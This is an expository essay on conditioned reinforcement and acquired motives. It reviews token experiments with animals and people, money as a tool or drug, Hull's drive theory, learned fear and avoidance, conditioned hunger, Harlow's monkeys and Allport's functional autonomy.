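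The black and yellow chips were therefore vulnerable to satiation, as one would expect of tokens with a single use. A third chip that could be exchanged for either peanuts or water would have tested Skinner's later claim, but Wolfe did not add one. Two studies in 1966 tried to test generalized reinforcers using brief signals instead of tokens, and found only weak, short-lived effects.

### Does having several uses protect a token from satiation?

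DeFulio and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2014 with six pigeons, in a chamber with a food dispenser at one end and a water dispenser at the other. The tokens were small lights on the walls, which a pigeon turned on by pecking a key. Green lights could be exchanged for food, red lights for water, and white lights for either. The bird had to peck another key a set number of times to open an exchange period, when it could turn off each light in return for three seconds of access to grain or 0.8 millilitres of water.

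The birds saved more tokens when it took more pecks to open an exchange. Saving reduced the number of pecks needed for each drink. If earning a token takes one peck and opening an exchange takes 100, a bird that exchanges its tokens one at a time pecks 101 times for each drink. A bird that saves twelve tokens pecks 112 times for twelve drinks, or about nine times for each. The saving is therefore not evidence that the birds liked having tokens. They saved fewer when the experimenters left the lights off, which suggests that the lights helped them keep track of what they had earned.

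In the main test of preference, the birds were short of water but had free access to food in their home cages. In some periods of each session they could earn green or white tokens at the food end, and in others they could earn red or white tokens at the water end. Each token took one peck to earn. At the food end, the birds earned about twice as many white tokens as green ones, which is unsurprising because only the white ones could be exchanged for water. The water end was more informative, because red and white tokens were equally easy to earn and could be exchanged for the same water. On average the birds earned 3.65 white tokens there for every red one, but the ratio ranged from 0.35 in one bird to 10.04 in another. Four of the six birds tended to prefer white.

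This is some evidence that a link to a second reinforcer made the white tokens stronger. But the birds spent 92% of their white tokens on water and could earn them at both ends of the chamber, so white lights may have led to water more often than red lights had.

There is better evidence that white tokens kept their value when the birds' needs changed. The pigeons worked for them both when thirsty, spending them mainly on water, and when hungry, spending them almost entirely on food. They earned red tokens mostly when thirsty and green tokens mostly when hungry.

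DeFulio and colleagues also varied the number of pecks required to earn each kind of token. When red or green tokens required 25 pecks each, hungry birds stopped earning them and relied on white tokens, which still required one. When the experimenters raised the requirement for white tokens instead, they sometimes had to go as high as 100 pecks to reduce earning by a similar amount. DeFulio and colleagues suggest that generalized tokens may be the more effective reinforcers. But the comparison was uneven, because a hungry bird could always switch from green tokens to white ones, but could switch from white to green only at the food end. At the water end, white tokens were its only way to get food, which could explain why it would peck so many times for them.

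The birds in these experiments were short of only one thing at a time. In 2015, Tan and Hackenberg, in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, made six other pigeons earn all their food and water during the sessions in which white tokens were available. They raised the price of each kind of token in steps, starting at one peck and going as high as 1,500 if the bird kept working. They then fitted a standard equation to the number of reinforcers each bird earned:

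log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

Q is the number earned at price C, and Q₀ is the number the bird would earn at a price close to zero. The constant k sets the range of the curve, and α measures how quickly earning falls as the price rises. At low prices, a 1% increase reduces earning by less than 1%, so the bird pecks more in total. Above a certain price, earning falls faster than the price rises, so the bird pecks less. After adjusting for how much the birds earned at the lowest price, Tan and Hackenberg found that this turning point averaged 331 for food tokens, 215 for white tokens and 99 for water tokens.

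The pigeons' choices followed the same order. They preferred food tokens to white ones and white ones to water tokens. They spent most of their white tokens on water when the alternative was a food token, and on food when the alternative was a water token. A white token therefore substituted for whichever specific token was unavailable.

The white tokens did not beat the food tokens, which suggests that a link to more reinforcers doesn't always make a token stronger. But the white tokens had a small disadvantage, because a bird spending one needed an extra peck to choose between food and water. The ranking also depended on the measure. When the work required rose after every reinforcer within a session, the most work the birds would do did not differ reliably between the three kinds of token. The results support a modest form of Skinner's claim, in which a token with several uses stays worth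 earning as needs change but isn't necessarily worth more than a token for what the animal wants most.

Experiments with children test satiation more directly. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarizes a 2018 experiment with children who had autism or developmental delays. The experimenters kept raising the work required for each reward until the child stopped. In a further test, they let two of the children eat snacks before the session. These two then gave up sooner when working for snacks but not when working for tokens, and they chose to work for leisure items such as toys instead of food, as Skinner's explanation predicts. Moher and colleagues (2008), in research that Hackenberg reviews, likewise found with adolescents that a wider range of backups made tokens less vulnerable to satiation.

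### Tokens that buy nothing

These results do not show that a generalized token can work without a backup, because the pigeons and the children could still exchange their tokens. Experiments with chimpanzees suggest that tokens depend heavily on exchange. In 1957 Roger Kelleher described chimpanzees that pressed a key to earn poker chips and had to save a set number before exchanging them for food. Their pressing became irregular when they had to save six chips and stopped when they had to save eight. They could still earn each chip as before, so if they had wanted the chips for their own sake, having to save two more should have mattered much less.

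Chimpanzees can save many more than eight chips. In an experiment that Kelleher published in 1958, which used a different schedule, they collected fifty before an exchange. They paused for long periods early in the session, when they had few chips, much as pigeons on long chain schedules hardly peck in the links furthest from food. The chimpanzees started working sooner if Kelleher gave them free chips first. These probably acted as a cue to work, because a large pile of chips had always meant that food was near.

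Kelleher's chips could be exchanged only for food, so they were not generalized reinforcers in Skinner's sense. A proper test would pair one token with a single backup reinforcer and another with several, then stop all exchanges and compare how long the animals worked for each. Neither pigeon experiment did this.

Other researchers have asked whether animals value tokens at all, or have only learned that handing something over brings food. In *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, Horn, Zewald and colleagues (2021) trained seven crows and four magpies to pass bottle tops or plastic rings through wire mesh to an experimenter in return for food. They then gave each bird ten tokens while the experimenter was out of its reach, to see whether it would pass them to birds in the next compartment, which in some trials could exchange them. The birds made only three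 successful transfers, all towards the exchange table and none to another bird.

The birds did not seem to treat the tokens as worth keeping either. Crows hid 6% of their tokens and magpies 2.3%, whereas ravens in a similar experiment had hidden about half. When no tokens were available, the birds sometimes pushed other objects through the mesh, although these had never earned them food. Horn and colleagues conclude that the birds focused more on exchanging than on the tokens as valuable objects. They cite similar observations of ravens and capuchin monkeys, which some researchers have attributed to a desire to exchange for its own sake.

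A crow that pushes a stick through the mesh may simply be hoping that the stick will work as well as a bottle top. Ravens generally hide objects more often than crows do, so the crows' failure to hide tokens is weak evidence that they did not value them.

Capuchins, at least, can distinguish tokens by the food they can be exchanged for. Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, offered five capuchins choices between different amounts of three foods, then taught them to exchange a different kind of token for each food. By varying the amounts, they estimated how many pieces of one food were worth one piece of another. They then checked whether the estimates were consistent. If one piece of food A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A should be worth about six of C.

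The monkeys' choices between foods passed this check in 23 of 24 sessions. Their choices between tokens passed it in all 12 sessions in which the experimenters could estimate every value. In the other 13, the monkey always chose one kind of token over another, whatever the amounts on offer. These choices may still have been consistent. In one of these sessions, one A token was worth 2.8 B tokens, and one B token was worth 4.3 C tokens, so one A token should have been worth about 12 C tokens. The experimenters never offered more than 6 C tokens, so a consistent monkey would have chosen A every time.

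The monkeys valued the preferred food more, relative to the others, when they chose between tokens than when they chose between foods. They may have focused too much on the kind of token and too little on the number. They may also have disliked handing over several tokens one by one, which took a few seconds each. Addessi and colleagues argue that capuchins can treat tokens as symbols, but a monkey could also choose consistently if each kind of token had simply acquired a value from the food that followed it. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* cites an experiment in which monkeys failed to plan how to use tokens to get the most reward, which suggests that their understanding is limited.

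### Token economies for people

A token economy applies the same method to a hospital ward, classroom or group home. Staff list the behaviours they want to encourage, give tokens for them, and offer a menu of things the tokens can buy. Allen and Kupfer, in *Token Reinforcement*, describe three rules that staff must set: what people have to do to earn a token, when they can exchange tokens, and what each item costs. A pupil might earn a point for every five sums, visit the class shop on Fridays, and spend ten points on extra computer time.

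Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set up an influential token economy for psychiatric patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Patients earned tokens for work and for looking after themselves, and exchanged them for cigarettes, snacks and passes to leave the grounds. *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics* (Ayllon and Azrin, 1965) reports six experiments that tested whether this arrangement was responsible for the patients' behaviour. Each time the experimenters stopped reinforcing a behaviour, it fell considerably, and it recovered at once when they resumed.

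In one of these experiments, 44 patients together worked about 45 hours a day at jobs on the ward when they had to work to earn tokens. The staff then gave them the tokens whether they worked or not, and within three weeks the total fell to about an hour a day. It returned to its earlier level when the patients had to work for tokens again.

The patients had therefore been working for the tokens, and had not come to enjoy the jobs enough to do them for nothing. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the tokens had become valuable in themselves, because patients could still exchange them for cigarettes and snacks throughout. Taking away these backups would have been a better test. Allen and Kupfer report that researchers also compared ordinary tokens with tokens unconnected to any backup, and concluded that conditioned reinforcement was probably involved.

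A similar 2023 experiment, summarized in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, compared three kinds of reward among people with and without disabilities: primary reinforcers, tokens the experimenters had paired with those reinforcers, and unpaired tokens. The paired tokens seemed to reinforce some participants' work, but less consistently than the primary reinforcers did. Even a token that can be exchanged for a reinforcer may therefore be a weaker reward than the reinforcer itself.

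Reviews generally find that token economies work while they are running. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026) summarizes reviews that found large effects in classrooms but often weak methods. Only 18 of the 96 studies in one review fully described the token economy they had used, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure matter. A 2000 Cochrane review of token economies for schizophrenia found only three randomized trials, with 110 patients in total. It concluded that the method might help with symptoms such as apathy and withdrawal, but that it was unclear whether the benefit outlasted the program.

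There is more reason to doubt that the effects last. In a 1972 review, Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin found that behaviour usually returned towards its earlier level once the tokens stopped, unless the staff had planned for the transition. One common plan is to gradually replace the tokens with praise, wages or the benefits of the behaviour itself. If the behaviour then continues, these new reinforcers may be maintaining it, so its persistence does not show that the person now values it for itself.

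Outside a program, people can also often get the backup rewards without tokens, so a token that works well in a clinic may lose much of its power at home. Hackenberg recommends restricting such access during training, because a pupil who can use the computer at any time has little reason to earn points for it. In *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, Kim, Shawler and Gilroy (2026) reviewed 31 experiments on how much people with autism or developmental disabilities would work for various rewards, and found that researchers rarely examined the effect of outside access.

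### Money as a tool and as a drug

Money has far more backups than any laboratory token, and adults have usually spent decades exchanging it, so if any generalized reinforcer can become independent of its backups, money should. In 2006 the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley contrasted two explanations of its appeal. On the tool account, people want money only for what they can exchange it for. On the drug account, money also stimulates other human motives without serving their original functions, somewhat as a drug can act on the brain's reward system without providing anything the body needs. Lea and Webley suggested that money might exploit the human tendencies to trade favours and to play with objects. They considered the tool account incomplete rather than wrong.

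Skinner thought that money acquired its power through its association with other reinforcers and could then keep that power without them. If the drug account is right and money draws on a liking for trade or play, some of its appeal never came from what it buys. A person's love of money would then not be a clear case of a means turning into an end.

The best evidence for the tool account is what happens when money loses its purchasing power. During Germany's hyperinflation in 1923, people hurried to spend their wages before prices rose again, and children played with bundles of banknotes. This resembles an extinction test on a national scale. Most people quickly stopped wanting to hold the notes, which suggests that a lifetime of exchanging money had not made it valuable to them apart from what it could buy.

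Lea and Webley's evidence for the drug account includes money illusion, the tendency to react to sums of money instead of what they will buy. In a survey that Eldar Shafir and colleagues published in 1997, people compared a woman who got a 2% raise when there was no inflation with another who got a 5% raise when inflation was 4%. Most recognized that the first was better off economically, but most also thought that the second would be happier. A larger number seems to appeal to people more than its purchasing power justifies. But adjusting for inflation takes effort, and in ordinary life a bigger raise usually buys more, so people may be using the number as a rough guide to purchasing power.

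People also resist new coins that replace notes of the same value, and often think money is an unsuitable present for a parent. These reactions show that people don't treat money as a perfectly neutral tool, but not that they want it for itself. Coins are heavier than notes, and a present can show that the giver has thought about what the other person would like.

Hackenberg's advice to practitioners raises another possible difficulty for the tool account. He says people value tokens they have earned more than free ones and find them more unpleasant to lose. Both buy the same things, so the difference cannot come from purchasing power. But it may come from the effort of earning them, in which case it would disappear if the tokens stopped buying anything.

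In 1953 Skinner gave the example of a miser who would starve rather than part with money, which seems to make no sense if money is only a tool. Unspent money protects against future misfortune, so someone who greatly overestimates the danger will save too much, but fear of future hunger does not easily explain starving now. Gordon Allport's explanation was that the miser's motive had outlived its origin. Some animals will not let go of tokens they could exchange for food, which suggests that the object itself can become attractive.

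Changing what money is useful for could help show why a miser hoards it. If the government announced that old banknotes would soon become worthless, a miser attached to the notes themselves would keep them, while one who cared about purchasing power would exchange them for new ones. But a miser who wanted to be rich for its own sake would also exchange them. To distinguish these last two, one could guarantee the miser a comfortable income for life. If the miser was hoarding as protection against poverty, the hoarding should then decline, at least once the miser trusted the guarantee.

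## Acquired drives: learned fear and the search for learned hungers

Conditioned reinforcement explains why an animal repeats an action, but not what made it act in the first place. In the 1940s many psychologists looked for an answer in the work of Clark Hull at Yale. Hull proposed that a bodily need, such as a lack of food, produces drive, a state that energizes behaviour. In his theory, a fall in drive soon after a response reinforces that response.

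Brown, in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), gives the core of the theory as a multiplication:

E = H × D

E is excitatory potential, the current strength of the animal's tendency to make a particular response. H is habit strength, which grows as reinforcement links that response to the situation. D is drive. A rat that has often got food by pressing a lever has a strong habit, but after a large meal its drive is low, so E stays below the level needed for a press.

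Drive multiplies every habit by the same amount, so it strengthens behavior without directing it. Suppose a rat's habit of turning left in a maze has a strength of 4 and its habit of turning right a strength of 2. If drive rises from 1 to 3, the gap between the two tendencies grows from 2 to 6, and the rat turns left more reliably. This helps if the food is on the left, but if the experimenter has moved it to the right, a hungrier rat will do worse.

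Hull first held that a response is reinforced when it is immediately followed by a reduced need. Coons (2014), in *Neal E. Miller*, points out that animals cannot detect some needs, such as the need to escape carbon monoxide, so these needs cannot move them to act. Hobart Mowrer and Neal Miller therefore restated the idea in terms of drives, meaning needs that the animal detects. Miller later delivered food through a tube into the stomachs of hungry rats when they made the correct choice in a maze. The rats learned without tasting or swallowing anything, which suggests that relief from hunger can reinforce a response. Such relief cannot be the only reinforcer, because rats also work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value.

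The theory did not explain why people stay active when their bodily needs are met. Brown notes that most people in a rich society are seldom very hungry, very thirsty or in severe pain. If only bodily needs produced drive, D would usually be close to zero for these people. E would then be close to zero too, however strong their habits were, and they would do very little. Hull's followers concluded that drive must also have learned sources, which they called acquired drives.

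A conditioned reinforcer rewards an action the animal has already taken, as a click rewards a dog for sitting, whereas an acquired drive pushes the animal to act. If a buzzer has often preceded a shock, the buzzer frightens a rat and gets it moving. When the buzzer stops, the relief rewards whatever the rat was doing.

### Miller's two compartments

In 1939 Mowrer proposed that fear is an acquired drive. Miller tested this in an experiment published in 1948, using 25 rats and a box with one white and one black compartment. The white compartment had a grid floor that could deliver shocks, and a sliding door led to the black compartment, which had a smooth floor.

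Miller first shocked the rats in the white compartment with the door open, and they learned to run to the black side. He then turned off the shock for the rest of the experiment. He put each rat back in the white compartment with the door closed. Turning a small wheel above the door opened it. If a rat had not turned the wheel within 100 seconds, Miller took the rat out and tried again later.

Thirteen of the 25 rats happened to turn the wheel several times in the early trials. They soon learned to turn it, and did so faster and faster. The other 12 turned it too rarely at first, and Brown reports that their fear extinguished before they could learn. Miller then disconnected the wheel and made a metal bar open the door instead. The 13 successful rats gave up the wheel and learned to press the bar, still without further shock.

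This meets a demanding standard, because the rats learned a new response and then replaced it when it stopped working. A habit of running away could not have produced either response, since neither the wheel nor the bar had ever ended a shock. Miller concluded that the white compartment made the rats afraid, and that the drop in fear when they escaped reinforced turning the wheel and pressing the bar.

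The colours of Miller's compartments complicate this conclusion, because rats are active at night and tend to avoid bright places. In *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape*, Guthrie, Blaes and Brown (1975) trained one group to escape from white to black, as Miller had, and another from black to white. The groups did not differ before the shocks or while they were learning. When the shocks stopped, the rats that ran from white to black ran faster and took nearly twice as many trials to give up. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the link between white and fear may not be entirely learned. But the other group also learned to escape, so a dislike of white can explain only part of the effect.

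Another possibility is that Miller's rats were frustrated because they had got used to running through an open door and now found it closed. In 1949 Judson Brown and Alfred Jacobs designed an experiment that avoided both problems. Both compartments of their box had black walls. They gave rats 22 pairings of a tone and blinking light with shock, half in each compartment, and never let the rats escape. They then turned on the tone and light without shock and opened a door, so that a rat could jump over a low hurdle into the other compartment. When it did, the tone and light stopped.

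The eight frightened rats jumped sooner and sooner over the first 20 trials. Eight control rats, which had received no shocks, became slower over the test's 40 trials. The frightened rats had no interrupted escape to frustrate them, and the compartment they jumped to was no darker than the one they left.

Harry Kalish extended this design in 1954 with 16 groups of eight rats. He varied the number of pairings with shock from 1 to 27, and then presented the signals without shock between 0 and 27 times. More pairings made the rats quicker to learn to jump the hurdle, and more presentations without shock made them slower to learn it. Some learning seemed to occur even after a single pairing. The strength of the drive therefore depended on the rats' history with the signal, as expected if the drive was learned.

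None of these experiments shows that fear had become independent of the shock. The rats may have been afraid because they still expected one. A study Robert Rescorla published in 1973 resembles a devaluation test for fear. He made rats afraid of a signal by pairing it with a very loud noise, then played the noise alone until they were used to it. Afterwards the rats were less afraid of the signal, although he had never presented it without the noise. Their fear therefore depended at least partly on how bad the expected event now was.

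### Does fear energize everything?

If fear adds to D in Hull's formula, it should strengthen whatever an animal is already inclined to do, not just motivate escape. Brown, Kalish and I. E. Farber tested this in 1951 by firing a toy pistol near rats and measuring how hard they jumped. Over four days they gave one group 28 pairings of a buzzer and light with shock. When the pistol went off during these signals, the rats jumped harder each day, while the jumps of a control group showed no consistent change. The jumps became smaller when the experimenters stopped the shocks, and partly recovered after a day's rest, as conditioned responses usually do.

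Fear can also stop behaviour. In 1941 William Estes and B. F. Skinner trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then sometimes played a tone for several minutes and gave a shock at the end. The rats eventually stopped pressing almost as soon as the tone began. On a simple reading of the formula, they should have pressed more, because fear had added to their hunger.

Brown answers that the tone also brings out a competing habit, such as crouching. If crouching is stronger than pressing, extra drive widens the gap and the rat crouches. This is possible, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because drive multiplying one habit or another could explain either an increase or a decrease in behaviour.

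Hull's theory also predicted that hunger and thirst together would produce more drive than either alone, but Brown found that experiments on the combination gave conflicting results. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, concludes that drive does not energize behaviour indiscriminately. Hunger seems to favour activities connected with food, and it affects a learned action only if the animal has had the chance to learn what the reward is worth when hungry. Similarly, the rats that Balleine fed until they were full kept pressing for food until they had tasted it on a full stomach. Hull's single, all-purpose drive is therefore probably a mistake, but learned fear can still be a real motive.

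### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Kalish's rats lost their fear when the signals came repeatedly without shock. Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne got a very different result with dogs in 1953. Each dog stood in one half of a box with a barrier across the middle. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock almost strong enough to lock the dog's muscles. The dog could escape the shock by jumping the barrier, or avoid it by jumping within the ten seconds. After a few shocks, the dogs were jumping in time.

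Solomon and his colleagues then turned off the shock permanently. The dogs typically kept jumping for 200 more trials, and many jumped faster as the trials went on. When the experimenters started to shock dogs for jumping, most still jumped, although they would have been safe staying where they were.

A dog that jumps in time has no way to learn that the shock is off, because jumping is followed by safety either way. The dog would have to stay put to notice the difference, and its fear prevents that. By contrast, a rat that presses a lever for food gets evidence that something has changed each time a press goes unrewarded.

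Solomon and Wynne's second explanation was that fear takes a moment to build up after a signal, so a practised dog may jump before it is fully afraid. Fear can extinguish only if the signal arouses it and no shock follows, so a quick jump protects the fear from extinction. If the dog is slow on one trial, it becomes afraid before it jumps, and the relief that follows reinforces jumping again. They also suggested that very strong shocks might produce fears that ordinary extinction can never completely remove.

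If these explanations are right, making the dogs stay with the signal should help stop the jumping. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne tried this by putting a sheet of glass above the barrier on some trials. The glass alone stopped few dogs from jumping when they next had the chance, and shocking them for jumping did little better, but the two together stopped most of them. Some dogs may have needed to learn both that staying was safe and that jumping now led to a shock.

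Avoidance can persist even as fear weakens. In 1963 Kamin and two colleagues trained rats to avoid shock, then measured their fear by playing the warning signal while they pressed a bar for food. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row slowed their pressing less than rats that had avoided it nine times in a row. The better-practised rats were therefore less afraid, although they avoided the shock at least as reliably. They may have been jumping out of habit, or because they calmly expected a shock if they did not. Either could also explain the dogs' persistence, so it does not show that they had come to want to jump for its own sake.

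### The search for a learned hunger

If a signal for shock can make an animal afraid, a signal for hunger might make it hungry. Myers and Miller tested this in 1954 in the box with black and white compartments. They put hungry rats in the white compartment and let them run to the black one for food 10, 30 or 70 times. They then fed the rats until they were full, put them back in the white compartment, and gave them a bar that opened the door. If the white compartment now made the rats hungry, leaving it should have reduced their hunger and reinforced pressing the bar.

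The rats learned to press the bar, but rats without the earlier training learned about equally well. Myers and Miller concluded that the rats probably wanted to explore. Without the untrained group, the experiment would have seemed to demonstrate learned hunger.

A 1953 experiment by Calvin, Bicknell and Sperling seemed more promising. They put rats in a striped, triangular box for half an hour a day over 24 days. One group had gone 22 hours without food each time, and the other only one hour. When both groups later had a meal in the box after about 12 hours without food, the rats that had been hungry there ate more. But the other rats might have learned to lie down and sleep in the box, which would have interfered with eating. Siegel and MacDonnel also repeated the experiment carefully and did not get the same result.

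Hunger might be hard to condition because it rises and falls slowly, whereas a shock starts and stops in an instant. Miller's laboratory got around this by electrically stimulating the brain. Coons's earlier encyclopedia article, *Miller, Neal Elgar* (2008), describes a site in the hypothalamus where a current made full rats eat ravenously until it was switched off. The experimenters could therefore turn on something very like hunger just as they presented a signal. They paired the two many times, but the signal alone never made a full rat eat.

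When Richard Cravens and Edward Renner reviewed research on conditioned appetitive drives in 1970, most attempts to condition hunger had failed. The brain-stimulation experiment is the most informative of these failures because it ruled out the most plausible alternative explanation for the others.

In 1983 Harvey Weingarten got full rats to eat in response to a signal that he had earlier paired with food, as Perszyk and Small (2023) describe in *Harvey P. Weingarten and Cue-Potentiated Feeding*. Six times a day for 11 days, hungry rats saw a light and heard a buzzer for four and a half minutes, and got evaporated milk in the last 30 seconds. They also heard a tone that never came with food. For the next 21 days the same food was always available. The rats still began to eat at once when the light and buzzer came on, as quickly as they had when hungry, but the tone had no such effect.

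The signal affected the timing of the rats' meals more than the amount they ate. In a second experiment, Weingarten compared days with and without the signal. The rats ate less after the meals that the signal had started, and their total for the day was almost the same. Weingarten's rats were lean, however, and Perszyk and Small note that nobody has tested whether obese animals compensate in the same way.

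It is doubtful whether this eating counts as learned hunger. A hungry animal will eat many foods, so a signal that produced hunger should increase its appetite generally. Petrovich (2006) used the place where rats had eaten as the signal, and concluded that it produced something more specific than hunger, closer to a craving. Similarly, a person who has just finished dinner may want cake at the sight of a bakery without wanting more potatoes. Holland (2002) notes that eating prompted by such signals especially interests researchers because it resembles situations in which people are thought to overeat.

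Hull's theory also fits poorly with the fact that animals usually approach signals for food. If a drive is a state that animals act to reduce, anything that turns it on should be unpleasant, and a full rat should try to escape a light that makes it hungry. Hull and his colleague Kenneth Spence dealt with this by adding a second source of motivation, which they called K. It comes from expecting a reward and grows with the reward's size, which explains why rats run faster for a large piece of food than for a small one. On this view, Weingarten's signal worked by making the rats expect milk, without having to make them hungry. Later researchers developed the idea into theories of cue-triggered wanting.

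Brain research gives another reason to distinguish a signal's ability to start behaviour from its ability to reward it. Perszyk and Small describe an experiment in which Petrovich and colleagues cut off communication between the amygdala and the hypothalamus in rats. The signal for food no longer made full rats eat, but signals for food could still pass on some of their significance to other signals. This second ability depends on a different pathway and is closely related to conditioned reinforcement.

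### Harlow's cloth mothers

Psychologists had also used acquired drives to explain why infants love their mothers. A mother feeds her baby, so the baby comes to associate her with relief from hunger and thirst and seeks her out. Harry Harlow challenged this explanation in 1958. He gave each of eight infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. Four got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one.

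All eight monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. If feeding produced the attachment, the four that fed from the wire mother should have become attached to it instead. But they went to it for milk and soon left, and their preference for the cloth mother grew as they got older, although they had had more time to associate the wire mother with food. When Harlow frightened the monkeys with a mechanical toy, they ran to the cloth mother.

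Harlow also argued that learned drives fade when the original reward stops, whereas affection for a mother can last for decades after she stops providing food. This second argument is weaker, because Solomon's dogs show that some learned motives last a long time, and adults can get many things from their mothers besides food.

The experiment rules out food as the main source of the monkeys' attachment, but it doesn't rule out learning. Soft contact seems to be a primary reinforcer for infant monkeys, and they could have learned to value a particular cloth mother because it provided that contact. Food also had some effect. When Harlow later offered infants two cloth mothers, only one of which gave milk, they preferred the one with milk for roughly their first hundred days.

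### Motives that come from repetition

All the explanations so far depend on pairing one event with another. In 1974 Solomon and John Corbit proposed the opponent-process theory, in which repetition alone can create a motive. An event that causes a strong feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, sets off an *a*-process that starts quickly and ends when the event does. The *a*-process sets off a *b*-process with the opposite feeling, which builds up slowly and takes longer to fade. At any moment, the person feels the difference between the two.

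The *a*-process stays about the same each time, but the *b*-process grows with repetition. Suppose the first dose of a drug produces an *a*-process of 10 and a *b*-process of 2. The user feels pleasure of 8, and then discomfort of 2 when the drug wears off. After many doses the *b*-process might have reached 8. The user now feels pleasure of only 2, followed by discomfort of 8. Ending that discomfort is a new reason to take the drug.

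The theory also applies to unpleasant events. First-time parachutists are often terrified during the jump and stunned after it. Experienced ones are less afraid, and feel elated for hours afterwards. Solomon and Corbit thought that people could come to jump for this elation, and so be attracted to an activity that originally frightened them.

Ducklings provide some of the more controlled evidence. They become attached to a moving object soon after they hatch, and call in distress when an experimenter takes it away. Michael Starr found in 1978 that the calls increased over repeated short exposures if these were a minute or two apart, but not if they were five minutes apart. This fits a *b*-process that grows when exposures are close together and fades between them. It also suggests that such a motive may need regular exposure to last, unlike one that has become permanently independent of its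 origins.

In 1975 Shepard Siegel found that rats that had become tolerant to morphine in one place were much less tolerant when they received it somewhere else. If tolerance depended only on the number of doses, the place should have made no difference. The rats had apparently learned to prepare for the drug where they expected it. Avoiding withdrawal cannot fully explain why people return to drugs months after withdrawal has ended.

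### How far fear can stretch

Learned fear is the acquired drive with the best evidence. Several laboratories have shown that it can motivate animals to learn new responses, and that it strengthens or weakens with their experience of the signal. Withdrawal also gives drug users a new motive, although this motive depends on learning as well as repeated use. Experimenters have not found comparable evidence for a learned hunger, and Harlow's experiments with monkeys are strong evidence against the idea that affection derives from food.

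Brown therefore tried to explain other human motives through fear. A child who hears warnings together with pain learns to feel anxious at the warnings alone. The child then hears the warnings together with remarks about money, such as that the family may go hungry if the money runs out before the end of the month. In time, an empty wallet causes anxiety, and getting money relieves it. On this account, people learn to be uneasy without money rather than learning a drive for money itself. Brown thought that the desires for affection, prestige and power might work the same way.

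The account correctly implies that people who are worried about money will sometimes do other things that relieve anxiety, such as getting drunk or going to the cinema. It is less able to explain why people who already have plenty of money want more. Brown replies that a multimillionaire may become distressed at being down to the last million, but if any sum can count as too little, it is hard to see what behaviour would contradict the account. Brown did not report an experiment that tested the account.

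Solomon's dogs suggest how such a fear could survive in someone no longer at risk of poverty. A miser who always saves never finds out what would happen without the savings, just as a dog that always jumps never finds out that the shock is off. Guaranteeing the miser an income might then change nothing at first, even if the hoarding came entirely from fear. The hoarding might decline only after the miser spent some of the money and saw that no disaster followed. If it continued after the fear had gone, that would be better evidence for Gordon Allport's claim that a motive can outlive its origin.

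## Functional autonomy: motives that outlive their origins

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but can become independent of them. He called this functional autonomy. One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living. The man is now a wealthy banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea more than ever.

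Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced everything adults want to a few inborn sources. Freud's followers traced human interests to sexuality. William McDougall held that a parental instinct motivates collectors of ornaments, philanthropists and mothers alike. Allport thought such short lists could not explain the variety of things people want.

### The argument

Allport's argument has three premises:

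- Adult motives grow out of earlier ones, such as the bodily needs of infancy.
- Some of these adult motives continue after the earlier motive has gone.
- A motive can move someone to act now only if it exists now.

These surviving motives therefore do not get their present force from the motives they grew out of. Any remaining connection is, in Allport's phrase, "historical, not functional".

It is hard to dispute that a motive has to exist now to move anyone now, but it is difficult to show that the earlier motive has gone. The banker still gets hungry, and at most the sea has stopped being useful for satisfying his hunger, since he can now eat without sailing.

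Allport also described adult motives as self-sustaining, which does not follow from these premises. He compared a mature motive to a tree that no longer draws nourishment from its seed. But such a tree still needs water and light, and a motive that has lost its first source of support may similarly depend on a new one.

Each of Allport's examples therefore has several possible explanations. The person may now want the thing for itself, as Allport thought. Or the person may be acting from habit, be slow to learn that the old reward has stopped, or be getting some other reward that nobody has noticed.

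### From mechanisms to drives

Allport took the core of his idea from Robert Woodworth, who had published it in 1918. Woodworth distinguished mechanisms, which are ways of getting something done, from drives, which set mechanisms going. If a man goes into business only for the money, the desire for money is his drive, and his ways of dealing with customers are mechanisms that serve it. Woodworth thought that as the man mastered the work, its problems would start to interest him in their own right, and the mechanism would become a drive.

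McDougall held that only instincts could drive behaviour. Woodworth, in *Dynamic Psychology*, saw no obvious reason why very general tendencies should be able to do this and more specialized abilities should not. In his view, chess players are driven by an interest in chess, and golfers by an interest in golf, rather than by a general curiosity. One could test this by taking away a chess player's board and offering an equally difficult game. Someone who just likes hard problems should soon be content with the new game, while someone who wants chess should keep looking for a way to play.

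### The sailor, the miser and the workman

Habit does not easily explain the banker's longing, because he is far from the ships and harbours that would trigger a sailor's habits. Slow extinction does not explain it well either, since the longing should then be weakening, and Allport supposed that it was growing.

A more plausible explanation is that the sea had rewards the man didn't notice at the time. He may have enjoyed company, adventure and a change of scene from the start, and may miss them now that he works in a bank. If so, he never valued the sea only for the wages, and this isn't a case of a means becoming an end. The example is also hypothetical. Allport wrote only that a sailor "may" have come to love the sea in this way, so it illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it.

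Allport's miser learned thrift in a time of need and became more miserly after the need had passed. A learned fear of poverty could explain this, because someone who constantly saves never tests whether the fear is still justified.

Allport's good workman is a better example. He cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work earns him no praise and costs him money, so he is probably no longer working well for the pay. Habit could explain why he follows his usual steps, but not why he would go back to fix an unusual flaw that no customer would see. If workmen do this, they seem to care about the result. They may also be avoiding the shame they learned to feel over bad work as apprentices, in which case the motive is more like an acquired fear than a love of workmanship.

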